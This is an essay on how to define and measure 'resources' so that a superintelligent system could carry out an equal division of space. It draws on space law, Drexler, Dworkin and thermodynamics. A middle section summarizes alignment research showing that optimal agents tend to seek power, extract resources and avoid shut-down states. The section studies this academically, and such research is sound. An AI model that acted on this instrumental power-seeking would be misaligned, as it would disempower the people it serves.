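# Defining "resources" so that a superintelligent system can carry out an allocation rule

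## What must an allocation rule specify before a machine can follow it?

"Give everyone an equal share of the universe's resources" is an allocation rule. Such a rule takes a description of what exists and who has claims, and assigns a share to each claimant, who may be a person, a group or some other being. The share may be goods, a flow of energy, purchasing power or influence. Rules like this often appear in proposals for a future with superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A recent example is AI Futures' *Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* covered on July 9, 2026. In this scenario, an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people hold tradable claims on distant parts of space, and some buy up other people's galaxies. The LessWrong essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*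 attacks this outcome as a permanent underclass.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) make an economic case for dividing space among all humans. They argue that most people live by selling their skills, which will earn little or nothing once machines surpass them, while owners of capital will earn extraordinary returns. They therefore want every human to own some capital. They propose using space because nobody yet owns the galaxies, whereas taking assets from present owners on Earth would provoke political opposition.

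Suppose a superintelligent system receives the sentence about equal shares as an instruction. Its world contains only two people, Ana and Ben, and two kinds of goods: the sunlight near Earth and ten distant galaxies. The obvious division, half the sunlight and five galaxies each, has several problems. Galaxies differ enormously in size, so one set of five may hold far more than the other. Half the sunlight could mean half the collecting area, half the power or every second day, and a collector close to the Sun shades the ones behind it. If Ana means to stay near Earth and Ben means to leave, neither wants half of each.

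The system might try a common measure, such as the number of stars, assuming a hundred billion per galaxy. The ten galaxies would then hold a trillion stars, while the sunlight comes from one. If Ana took all the sunlight, Ben would be entitled to one extra star somewhere far away. He could reasonably object that the sunlight is available today and that the nearest large galaxy is about two and a half million light-years away. A machine could easily carry out either computation, but the instruction doesn't specify which one to use.

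### The blanks in the rule

An allocation rule must specify at least six things: which goods it covers, the unit for measuring them, how to compare unlike goods, who can claim a share, what powers come with a share, and when the division and any revisions take place.

The rule must first specify which goods it divides, and these may be positions in space rather than matter and energy. Foresight Institute's *David Friedman James Bennett space development property rights legal considerations* summarizes a seminar at which David Friedman, a proponent of anarcho-capitalism, argued that space is mostly not scarce but certain positions in it are. The examples were geosynchronous orbit, the L4 and L5 points (where a station can hold its position relative to two larger bodies with little fuel), asteroids rich in useful material, and "solid angle on the sun" (in effect, an unobstructed view of it).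 Friedman would not make property of things that are not scarce. On that view, Ana and Ben should divide the positions that receive sunlight, and the sunlight itself may need no owner.

The rule must also specify a unit. Peterson and colleagues repeat a calculation by Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist concerned with AI risk, in which every person alive would get 50 star systems if humanity kept one galaxy out of 100 billion. Stars are easy to count but vary widely, so some people prefer a physical quantity. One candidate is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The amount depends on the surroundings as well as on the energy store. An engine that draws heat at temperature T_hot and releases waste heat at T_cold can turn at most the fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot into work. For a store at 600 kelvin, that limit is 50 percent in surroundings at 300 kelvin and 99.5 percent in surroundings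 at 3 kelvin, near the temperature of deep space. Giving people equal amounts of energy in different places can therefore give them unequal amounts of free energy.

A related candidate is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from thermal equilibrium, the state in which all temperature differences have evened out and no more work is available. It equals S_max − S, where S is the system's present entropy (a measure of how far its energy has spread out) and S_max is its entropy at equilibrium. For a system together with its surroundings, this gap multiplied by the temperature of the surroundings gives the maximum work. Engines and computers run by using up this gap, so it is reasonable to treat negentropy as the basic resource. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* does so. It argues that a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the negentropy of one, and that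 negentropy can power computation and so provide years of subjective existence, so the owner of a single galaxy dies about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. This is a good argument against treating cosmic inequality as a matter of bigger mansions. It is a weaker argument that Ana, who may care about living near Earth more than about living for trillions of years, should accept negentropy as the measure of her share.

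To compare unlike goods, economists would start with a utility function, which represents numerically how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. If Ana's function assigns 10 to having the sunlight and 2 to having the galaxies, while Ben's assigns 3 and 9, then Ana prefers the sunlight and Ben prefers the galaxies. But the numbers don't show whether Ana would enjoy the sunlight more than Ben would enjoy the galaxies, because multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 100 would still describe the same preferences. More generally, a function u is interchangeable with any function a·u + b where a is positive. An instruction to give Ana and Ben "equal utility" therefore has no definite meaning until someone adds a convention that relates the two scales.

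A rule that divides resources among "everyone" must also define who that includes. James Bennett, the other speaker at the Foresight seminar, described the international conference that divided the radio spectrum by giving each entity one slot. Small nations received large amounts of bandwidth, which they could then sell. Dividing the spectrum equally among states gave people very unequal shares, and Bennett concluded that a rule has to settle "who counts as equal". He also thought that an equal dividend would need an instantaneous headcount, since otherwise people would breed or migrate to collect more of it. If Ana can copy herself the night before the count, Ben's share may fall from a half to a third.

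Suppose all this is settled and Ben holds five galaxies. He still needs to know whether he may sell them, burn them for energy, leave them to his children or keep Ana's ships out. *Plan A* would let owners sell, while its LessWrong critic would ban sales, loans against the claim and thousand-year leases. The two approaches could start with the same division and lead to very different distributions a century later.

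A rule must also specify whether to divide everything at once or leave most of it for later. The LessWrong critic suggests allocating the first 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years by some future civic process or competition. The critic credits *Plan A*'s supplement on space governance with a comparable idea, which is to allocate 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century, and 10 percent in a millennium. Whether the rule can be revised is a separate question. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that new institutions lapse unless their members reauthorize them. Its model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and those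 came into force four years later. The essay adds that the temporary terms helped to bring other countries in.

### What "implementable" means

An allocation rule is implementable if its wording lets the system compute the division and lets others check the result, even when people try to exploit that wording. A superintelligent system might be able to follow the rule "Make Ana and Ben equally happy", but Ben could not verify the answer. "Five galaxies each" is easy to compute and check, but also easy to exploit, because whoever chooses first can take the five largest. The problem is worse if the chooser can also influence whether a big galaxy and its small companions count as one galaxy or several.

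Economists use "implemented" in another sense, to mean that self-interested play leads to the outcome the rule prescribes. Write R for the claimants' true preferences and f(R) for the set of divisions the rule approves given those preferences. A mechanism is a game in which each claimant sends a message and a function turns the messages into a division. The mechanism implements f if, for every possible R, the divisions that result at equilibrium are exactly those in f(R). Equilibrium usually means that no claimant could do better by changing only their own message.

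Under the rule "the sunlight goes to whoever values it more on an agreed scale, and the galaxies go to the other", Ben will exaggerate if the system simply asks how much he values the sunlight and he prefers it even slightly to the galaxies. Economists design procedures that discourage such exaggeration. That work is relevant to the exploitation part of the broader standard whenever the division depends on what claimants report about themselves. However, it doesn't supply the details missing from the rule. A division by stellar mass relies on telescope measurements, so false reports of preference don't threaten it, but stellar mass may still be the wrong thing to measure. And no procedure can divide "resources" until someone has listed what Ana and Ben are dividing.

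### Inheritance Day and the messy question

The best-known proposal of this kind is in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized nanotechnology. Drexler expected self-replicating machines to make the resources of space usable, and asked who should own those resources. In the main text, he writes that universal wealth requires only that the division of space give everyone "a significant share". He discusses equality in an endnote, where he compares three approaches.

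The first approach gives ownership to whoever arrives and puts a thing to use, as with homesteads and mining claims. Drexler rejects this because one person could release a replicator to rework all unclaimed objects as fast as it could reach them, and thereby claim them. Peterson and colleagues add that a race to homestead wastes much of the value at stake. The second approach divides space equally and keeps redividing it as the population changes. Drexler objects that fast-growing groups would then absorb nearly everything, even if 99 percent of humanity limited its births. If the remaining one percent doubled every 25 years while everyone else held steady, it would outnumber the rest in under 170 years.

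Drexler prefers to divide the resources of space once. Everyone would receive an equal share in "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership" and provide for any descendants out of it. The division would happen on an agreed date, Inheritance Day, for which Drexler proposed April 12, 2011. He doesn't specify what the equal shares would contain, and calls the meaning of "equal division" "a messy question best left to lawyers".

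So Drexler gave firm answers on the date and on the powers of owners, but said almost nothing about the goods, the unit or the method of comparison. The claimants are also less clearly defined than they seem. The note divides space among "all people". Peterson and colleagues restate the proposal as covering every human being alive on the day. Finney (2001), in *Re: Land rights*, a message to an online mailing list, makes each resident of Earth a recipient, which would exclude an astronaut in orbit. These definitions are equivalent for ordinary purposes, but a machine that had to list the owners would produce different lists from them.

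The legal basis for private inheritance is weaker than the note suggests, because the treaty Drexler quotes in its support forbids it. Drexler writes that a treaty has already declared space "the common heritage of all mankind". Zell (2015), in *Putting a Mine on the Moon*, explains that this phrase comes from the Moon Agreement, which applies it to the Moon and other celestial bodies and explicitly prohibits the appropriation of property in outer space.

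Finney's own worry was enforcement. The usual defence of a one-off division relies on the Coase theorem in economics, which holds that if title is clear and bargaining has no costs, trade will move resources to efficient uses whoever owns them first. By that reasoning, Finney remarked, "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up". But homesteaders are on the spot to defend what they hold and distant owners are not, so the deeds back on Earth could become worthless. The theorem has a second limit that matters more for defining a share. It assumes clear title, which an undefined "equal share" doesn't provide, and it guarantees efficiency but not equality, so the outcome could be efficient even if Ana owned everything.

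Tracy Harms's paper "Dividing the Cosmic Pie" took up the messy question soon afterwards. It appeared in an appendix to the proceedings of Nanocon 1, a nanotechnology conference held in Seattle in February 1989. Drexler gave the keynote address there, according to Cramer's *Report on Nanocon 1* (1989). Peterson and colleagues cite Harms for the point that what counts as an equal share depends on each individual's assessment, and that these assessments can differ greatly. The difference between Ana's and Ben's assessments is a mild example.

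In 2017 Peterson and colleagues still called the definition of an equal share of space "a hard problem that remains unsolved to date". They considered "I cut, you choose" a promising protocol and proposed releasing the shares gradually so that inexperienced owners could not squander them. They did not claim that either idea completed the definition.

### Why a superintelligent system makes the blanks matter more

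When property rules are vague, courts fill the gaps as disputes arise. A machine that follows rules literally removes some of that flexibility. Peterson and colleagues describe a small example from 2016 involving the DAO, a program on Ethereum, a network that executes its users' contracts exactly as written. Attackers used a bug to withdraw about 60 million US dollars' worth of funds that the designers never meant to release. The Ethereum community then created a new version of the network in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent for a system built on the principle that "code is law". They also think that a formal proof of correctness might have prevented the trouble. But such a proof can only show that a program matches its specification, and "an equal share of the universe's resources" does not yet have one.

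The reset worked because the stolen goods were entries in a ledger, but claims to territory in space can't be reversed that way. Suppose the system launches a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light to claim territory under a faulty definition, and people notice the error ten years later and send a correction by radio. The signal gains on the probe at only one percent of the speed of light, so it catches up 1,000 years after launch, when the probe is 990 light-years away. Delays between galaxies are far longer. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* imagines a trade in which one party has kept its side of the bargain for two million years and the other turns out to have cheated. The same piece cites a suggestion in *Plan A*'s space supplement to enforce property rights through requirements on the probes that colonists send out. That would answer Finney's objection about absent owners,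 but it would also put the definition of a share, including any mistakes, aboard every probe.

A second difficulty is the gap between wording and intent. A superintelligent system could search the possible readings of a rule far more thoroughly than any lawyer, and so could the systems that advise the claimants. Drexler anticipated some of this. If anyone found a way to multiply human reproduction rates by ten before Inheritance Day, the date would move back to April 12 of the preceding year, "and the paperwork sorted out later". This clause doesn't cover a ninefold increase. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that people could clone themselves to gain from later rounds of allocation, or raise offspring who shared their aims, possibly in secret. The essay's author proposed to count all clones as one entity and suggested that forcing one's aims on other offspring might violate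 universal rights. Each repair needs its own definition, here of "clone" and of "forcing", which an adversary can then try to exploit.

Timing makes both problems harder. Unless the drafters let the AI decide what the words mean, they have to fix the definition in a treaty or technical specification before the system acts on it. Drexler wanted a specific proposal made public as early as possible because, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued, people who need to coordinate tend to settle on a conspicuous option. Proposing early has some merit, since agreement is easier before anyone knows who stands to win. But drafters who write the definition early can use only what they know at the time. Cramer reports that panellists at Nanocon kept analysing one change at a time while treating the rest of society as frozen, and that Drexler himself warned that this method can lead to seriously wrong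 conclusions. In *Plan A*, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. If negotiators added a clause on space, their definition of a resource would be eleven years old when the first superintelligent system had to apply it.

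## What counts as a resource?

Any test of what belongs in the pool will admit iron ore and farmland, so harder cases are more useful for comparing the tests. One is uranium in 1930, when people valued its ores mainly for radium and for colouring glass. Another is a slot in geostationary orbit, the ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Others are a mathematical proof or the design of a machine, an hour of somebody's labour, a living body, and a forest that Ana wants nobody to touch, herself included.

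A workable test should count the uranium and the orbital slot as resources, because whoever gets them can do things that others then cannot. It should exclude the proof, which everyone can have at once, and the labour and the body, which are not available for others to divide. The forest is harder to classify. It has to be counted somehow, because Ana loses something if Ben fells it, but counting it as timber misses what she values about it.

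### Lists of things

Congress's 2015 space-mining law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title, defines a space resource as "an abiotic resource in situ in outer space" and lists water and minerals as included. "Abiotic" means non-living, and "in situ" means still in its original place. The definition limits where the resource is and what it is made of, but it uses the word "resource" to define a resource. A judge can work with that, but it doesn't help a machine decide whether ordinary moon dust qualifies. An article in The Space Review points out that Congress also left "commercial recovery" undefined, although it had defined the phrase in a different law.

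The international definitions are similar. A working group at The Hague added that the resource must be extractable or recoverable, according to Marques de Azevedo's *Space Resource Activities and the New Space Age*. A note to its definition excludes satellite orbits, the radio spectrum and solar energy. In July 2025, the chair and vice-chair of a United Nations working group, Freeland and Ahmed, put the same exclusions in square brackets in their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. Square brackets usually mark wording that states have yet to agree on. The bracketed text also excludes "other resources not of a physical nature", which wrongly implies that sunlight is not physical. The group was still negotiating in April 2026, when its chair reported a target of consensus by 2027, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. The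 group scheduled the first of six further meetings for September 24, as Ünüvar (2026) also notes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*.

Space lawyers can leave out orbits and spectrum because the International Telecommunication Union already manages them. An allocation rule that copied the list without the Union would leave geostationary orbit to whoever got there first. The list does handle uranium well, because uranium in an asteroid was as much a mineral in 1930 as it is today, whether or not anyone knew how to use it. The word "abiotic" also keeps living bodies out of the pool, but it is a crude test because a digital mind running on a chip is abiotic too.

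Listing something as a resource doesn't settle whether anyone may own it. The 2015 law entitles US citizens to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" what they recover, subject to the country's international obligations, chiefly those under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II of the treaty, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national ..." by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

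The Congressional Research Service's *Space Resource Extraction* (2024) describes two readings of that article. Under the first, mining is appropriation, because a miner has to keep others away from the site and ends up owning part of it. Under the second, the treaty bans only claims of sovereignty, so a company can own a tonne of ice much as a trawler's crew can own its catch without owning the sea. Congress took the second view and stated that the United States was asserting no sovereignty over any celestial body. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles led by the United States, also take this view, and Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) counted 70 signatories in August. But by October 2025 there was still no "common understanding" on a proposed clause to the same effect in the UN draft, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to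 the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

Marques de Azevedo defends extraction by arguing that the treaty grants a freedom to use space and does not expressly forbid mining. A satellite operator already has exclusive use of a geostationary position for the satellite's lifetime without owning it. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, replies that exclusion is appropriation, and applies this even to the "safety zones" that the Accords would put around mining sites. He proposes sharing access to whatever lies inside the zones.

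Any reading of the treaty that permits mining must distinguish using a celestial body from appropriating it, and a superintelligent system could exploit a poor distinction. Marques de Azevedo accepts that consuming a whole celestial body would be appropriation. The treaty doesn't define "celestial body", but another article in The Space Review gives its accepted meaning as any natural body outside Earth's atmosphere, down to meteoroids. Taken literally, these two positions would let a machine mine an asteroid until only a boulder was left, yet forbid it to collect a pebble, because the pebble is a whole celestial body. Marques de Azevedo suggests that states might agree to exempt very small bodies, which would allow the machine to collect the pebble but wouldn't stop it from mining nearly all of the asteroid.

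### Whatever is useful with the technology people have

In *World Resources and Industries* (1933), the economist Erich Zimmermann argued that "resource" refers to a function that a thing performs for people, so he thought it was a mistake to define resources by listing substances. His best-known line is "Resources are not, they become." In his view, a substance is only "neutral stuff" until people want something from it and know how to get it.

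A thing can be called a resource at a given date if the technology of that date can convert it, alone or with other things, into something that somebody wants. Lunar ice is becoming a resource. The Congressional Research Service notes that propellant often makes up as much as 90 percent of a rocket's mass, so water that a crew could turn into fuel on the Moon would save the cost of launching fuel from Earth. Antarctic ice contains the same molecules but has no such use. Asteroid metals are further from becoming a resource. Two companies that hoped to mine them, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, raised nearly 55 million dollars between them but failed to make a profit, and their buyers used the technology for other purposes.

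Zimmermann's account describes economic history well but works poorly for the uranium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission at the end of 1938. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235, the readily fissile form, releases about 80 trillion joules, as much as burning some 2,700 tonnes of coal. Suppose a rule in 1930 had given Ana a coalfield and Ben a uranium deposit, plus a little coal because uranium was used to colour glass and the market for that glass was poor. The shares would have been equal by the test but very unequal ten years later. The problem begins with what the rule counted as a resource. Whether to reopen a division after such a discovery is a separate question about the terms of a share.

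Drafters could try to fix this by choosing whose technology counts. If they choose what is publicly known on the day of the division, a claimant who has secretly found a use for a seemingly worthless rock can ask for it and get it without having it counted toward their share. Claimants advised by a superintelligent system will often be in this position. If the drafters instead choose any technology that the system can foresee, almost all matter counts as a resource, since a capable enough machine can at least build with it, and only the system can check its verdicts.

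The test also covers people. Zimmermann counted health and knowledge among a society's resources, which makes sense if the aim is to explain why some nations are rich. But if the test decided what enters a common pool, the pool would include a surgeon's working hours as well as coal. The test doesn't settle how to treat the forest. The forest may serve Ana by being left alone, but the drafters would have to specify that in the definition, because a machine that looked for what technology can make out of a forest would start with timber.

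### Whatever widens an agent's options

Alignment researchers approached resources differently, by asking what a capable machine would try to acquire whatever its goals were. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the universe as a set of separate regions. At each time step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The set of resources it sends to region i, R_i, determines the set of actions it can take there, A_i(R_i). An action changes the state of its region and may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility function is a sum with one term per region, and the agent follows the plan that leads to the final state with the highest utility.

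In this model, a resource is anything that can make actions available to the agent, whether or not it is matter or energy. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a technology as a resource that the agent must have before it can convert some resources into others.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" also considers when the agent will leave a region alone. It defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields new ones, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can change its utility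 by at most Δu, it still extracts whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than Δu.

In the Bit Universe, a worked example, each region is a string of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles the bit, while flipping a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit. The agent's goal is to maximize the number of ones, weighted by region. If a region has weight zero and there are enough zeros elsewhere worth flipping, every optimal plan burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If a region has positive weight, the agent burns its bits or makes them ones, leaving at most one zero.

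As a resource in this model, Ana's forest is worth roughly ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter. The value Ana places on leaving the forest untouched belongs in the model's utility function, so it doesn't count as a resource.

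The model also lacks a number for how much a resource widens an agent's options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supply one. They define the power of being in a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for one possible goal. D is a probability distribution over such goals, and E is the average over D. V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward an agent starting at s can collect, with reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its starting state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

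Turner and colleagues work this out for three states, drawing each state's reward at random between 0 and 1:

- From a dead end, such as having been shut down, the agent can only stay where it is. The average reward is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
- From a second state, the agent can stay or visit one neighbour, but each visit forces it to return at the next step. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.
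- From a third state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbour and settle there. It picks the better of the two, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

A drafter could then say that a thing is a resource to the extent that holding it raises the holder's POWER. This definition correctly counts uranium as a resource in 1930, because V* assumes perfect play and a perfect player would have used fission, though nobody at the time could have computed that. Perfect play also makes proofs worthless, since an ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that hard-to-compute logical truths may be worth acquiring only for agents with limited computing power, which includes every real agent. Their model counts a design as a resource, so a rule based on it would ration designs even though everybody could have copied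 them.

The choice of D matters even more. If D puts all of its weight on the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of the three. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing D. They take any distribution, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and prove that the state with more options has the higher POWER in at least as many shuffles as it has the lower. That is reasonable for a machine whose goals are unknown, but we know that Ana wants one forest left standing, and an average over every goal that someone might have gives hers almost no weight.

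The forest's score is also odd because postponing the felling counts as a gain, while a binding promise never to fell the forest would count as a loss. Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it closes off options. A standing forest likewise keeps options open, including felling it later.

Later work has extended and criticized these results. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of perfect play and covers a much wider range of decision procedures. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticizes the whole family of theorems, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asked how sensitive Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result was to changes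 in the toy model. These criticisms are mostly aimed at the prediction that AI will seek power, and a definition of resources could still work without that prediction.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a problem that is harder to solve under this definition. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. If Ana has a ship and Ben has a telescope, each can do things that the other cannot. We can't say who has more without assigning weights to the things they might do, and an equal division requires that comparison.

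POWER also describes a single agent in its environment. A rule for dividing resources among several claimants is mainly meant to govern how one claimant's gains affect the others' power. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### Whatever one person's use denies to another

Friedman argues in *Property Rights in Space* that only some things in space need owners. Ownership rewards people for producing and maintaining things, and when supply is limited it provides a simple rule for who gets to use them. But someone has to detect and stop trespassers, and anyone else who wants to use the thing has to find the owner and strike a deal. Friedman thinks these burdens outweigh the benefits for empty space, because ships are tiny and rarely get in each other's way.

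Geostationary orbit is the only one of the scarce positions Friedman listed at the Foresight seminar that is already getting crowded, and an owner there would have a reason to clear away a dead satellite and sell the place. He adds that the owner would own an orbit, since "the same volume ten minutes later" has no meaning until someone says relative to what. A clear view of the Sun becomes worth owning only in the far future, when collectors around the Sun absorb most of its output. Asteroids are plentiful enough that he sees no general shortage soon, though he would give a hollowed-out one to the people who did the work. His two considerations conflict for writings, because somebody has to write a book, which favours copyright, but one person's reading doesn't stop anyone else from reading another copy.

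Friedman asks what should be property, a narrower question than what counts as a resource, but his point about scarcity can serve as a test for resources. By that test, a thing is a resource if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Economists call such things rival. O'Brien uses a grid from the economist Elinor Ostrom that sorts goods by whether they are rival and whether anyone can keep others from using them. He classes sunlight as non-rival, but he classes the lunar peaks where the Sun almost always shines as rival, because a collector on a peak takes up the ground.

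Friedman and O'Brien seem to disagree about sunlight because they have different scales in mind. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so at present nobody's solar panel deprives anyone else of a noticeable amount. A civilization that built collectors all around the Sun could use all of it. If drafters tested for rivalry by looking at present shortages, they would leave sunlight out of the pool, and the first claimant with self-replicating machines could take it. The same test would have left out uranium in 1930, before fission was discovered. It is safer to test whether it is physically possible for two people to use the same unit for the same purpose. This test would have counted uranium as rival even in 1930, because two people can't split the same atom.

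This test classifies the proof and the design correctly, at least once they exist, but secrets need more care. Friedman points out that a prospector who knows what an asteroid contains can keep that knowledge secret by saying nothing, and that the prospector has an advantage over everyone else only while it stays secret. If only some people have seen a survey of the asteroids, dividing the asteroids equally would still leave those people with an advantage.

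If Ana and a neighbour both want the forest left alone, both can have what they want. But if Ben wants timber from it, he and Ana cannot both be satisfied. Whether the forest is rival depends on which uses are compared, so the test needs a list of uses that includes being left alone.

### Why bodies and talents need separate treatment

Labour and human bodies pass three of the four tests. They are as rival as anything else, since a surgeon who spends an hour on one patient cannot spend it on another, and a kidney can serve only one person at a time. They are also useful, and command over them widens one's options. Only the remaining test, a list, can exclude them, and it does so by stipulation.

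The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the problem with counting people's talents as resources to be allocated. In "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" (1981), he imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. He then asked whether their talents should be auctioned along with the land. If they were, a gifted person would have to outbid everyone else for her own time, at a price equal to what her most lucrative work could earn, which Dworkin called the slavery of the talented.

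Suppose Ana could earn 100 a day as a surgeon, Ben could earn 20 a day as a gardener, and each has 300 working days in the year. Their days are worth 36,000 in total, so an equal share is 18,000. Ben can buy all of his own time for 6,000 and has 12,000 left over. Ana's time costs 30,000, so she starts the year 12,000 in debt. She can pay it off with 120 days of surgery, but gardening at Ben's rate would take 600 days, twice as many as she has. The equal division therefore requires Ana to do some surgery to clear her debt, while Ben can spend his time as he likes.

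Dworkin thought fairness required compensating people with less marketable talents. He proposed basing the amount on the insurance they would have bought against that bad luck. The compensation would be in money, and nobody would have a claim on anyone else's time.

Superintelligent systems would not remove this problem. If human skills earn little once machines surpass them, as Peterson and colleagues expect, nobody will bid for Ana's surgery. But some people may still want a human singer or a human companion, and those who could fill such roles would then be in Ana's position. Bodies would also still need protection, because their matter and chemical energy would stay useful even if wages fell. A rule that divided all free energy would include several hundred million joules stored in each adult, mostly as fat. The definition of resources therefore has to exclude people's skills and bodies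 explicitly. The exclusion also needs a boundary, since a pacemaker, a stored embryo and a brain implant that runs on a distant server are all arguably parts of somebody.

### Which cases each definition gets wrong

| Case | List of materials | Useful with known technology | Widens options | Denies use to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium before fission | Right, if "minerals" is on the list | Wrong: counts as a source of radium and pigment | Right, but nobody could compute it | Right, if the test is physical |
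| Geostationary place | Wrong: left out | Right, once satellites exist | Right | Right |
| Proof or design | Right: left out | Wrong: included | Wrong: includes designs | Right: left out |
| Labour | Right: left out | Wrong: included | Wrong: included | Wrong: included |
| Living body | Right: left out | Wrong: included | Wrong: included | Wrong: included |
| Forest left alone | Wrong: missing, or listed as material | Depends on whether being left alone is a function | Wrong: fuel, or an option to fell later | Right, if being left alone is a listed use |

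The list makes few mistakes, mainly because the people who wrote it had most of these cases in mind. It offers no guidance about things nobody has thought of yet, and a superintelligent system would come across many of them. The rivalry test does, and a separate rule about persons can correct its two errors. Drafters could therefore reasonably define the pool as every physical thing or position that two claimants could not both use as they wish, except for persons and their labour. But this definition only determines what is in the pool. A tonne of uranium ore and a tonne of gravel both qualify, and the rule still includes no way to compare their value.

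## Can shares be measured in a physical unit?

Mass is easy to measure and add up, but for now a tonne of uranium ore and a tonne of gravel are very unequal shares. Fission releases less than a tenth of one percent of uranium's rest energy (the energy given by E = mc²), and nobody knows a practical way to get even that much out of gravel. Mass would be a better unit if a superintelligent system could release all of this energy. A kilogram of anything has a rest energy of about 9 × 10^16 joules, so gravel would then be as good a fuel as uranium.

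On a cosmic scale the problem gets worse, because very little of the mass is in objects that people know how to use. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated what a civilization could gather from a supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters) about 330 million light-years across. Dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the mass, gas between the galaxies 14 percent, stars less than 1 percent, and planets and other solid matter about 0.001 percent. They think dark matter might serve as fuel if its owner could make it annihilate, but may be useless for building anything that processes information. If Ana got her kilograms in stars and Ben got his in dark matter, Ben might have nothing he could use.

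### Dividing the Sun

Sunlight is more uniform. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a short sketch from 2026, defines a share as one nine-billionth of the Sun's output in watts, which owners could collect or rent out. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so each of 9 billion people would get about 4 × 10^16 watts. That is roughly 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now, about 2 × 10^13 watts. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector for one share would cover 31 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa.

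The sketch supports the scheme partly on the grounds that solar panels are hard to hide, so the scheme would be easy to check. A commenter who preferred to divide the surfaces of the Moon and planets conceded that plots on Mars would be less interchangeable. Both points favour watts, but watts don't measure several things that matter to the holder of a share.

Earth intercepts roughly four shares of sunlight. Unless the rule sets those shares aside, their owners could legally block the planet's sunlight. The sketch acknowledges this gap and suggests heavy fees for blocking light from reaching an inhabited body.

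A share measured in watts also doesn't include the material to build a collector. If collectors weighed one kilogram per square metre, capturing all the Sun's light at Earth's distance would take about 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms of material, or 85 percent of the mass of Mercury. Building closer to the Sun takes less material, because the light is stronger there, but it blocks light from reaching everyone farther out. The sketch leaves open when that should be allowed.

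A deeper problem with counting energy is that using it doesn't destroy it. Suppose Ana's collector shades Ben's. It absorbs sunlight, does useful work and eventually gives off the same number of watts as heat. If that heat flows outward to Ben, he receives as many watts as before, so under a rule that counts watts he has lost nothing. But suppose Ben runs his machines at 300 kelvin and Ana's collector radiates at 400. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, so by the engine limit given earlier, 1 − T_cold/T_hot, Ben could have turned up to 95 percent of the original sunlight into work. He can turn at most 25 percent of Ana's waste heat into work. Ana has used up free energy, so a fair rule would have to count that instead.

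### Free energy, computation and the value of waiting

If people or digital minds mainly want computation, it might seem better to measure shares in computation directly. Physics sets a minimum physical requirement for one kind of operation, erasing information. Erasing a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one. This lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much. If it rises in an environment at temperature T, that environment must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's bound.

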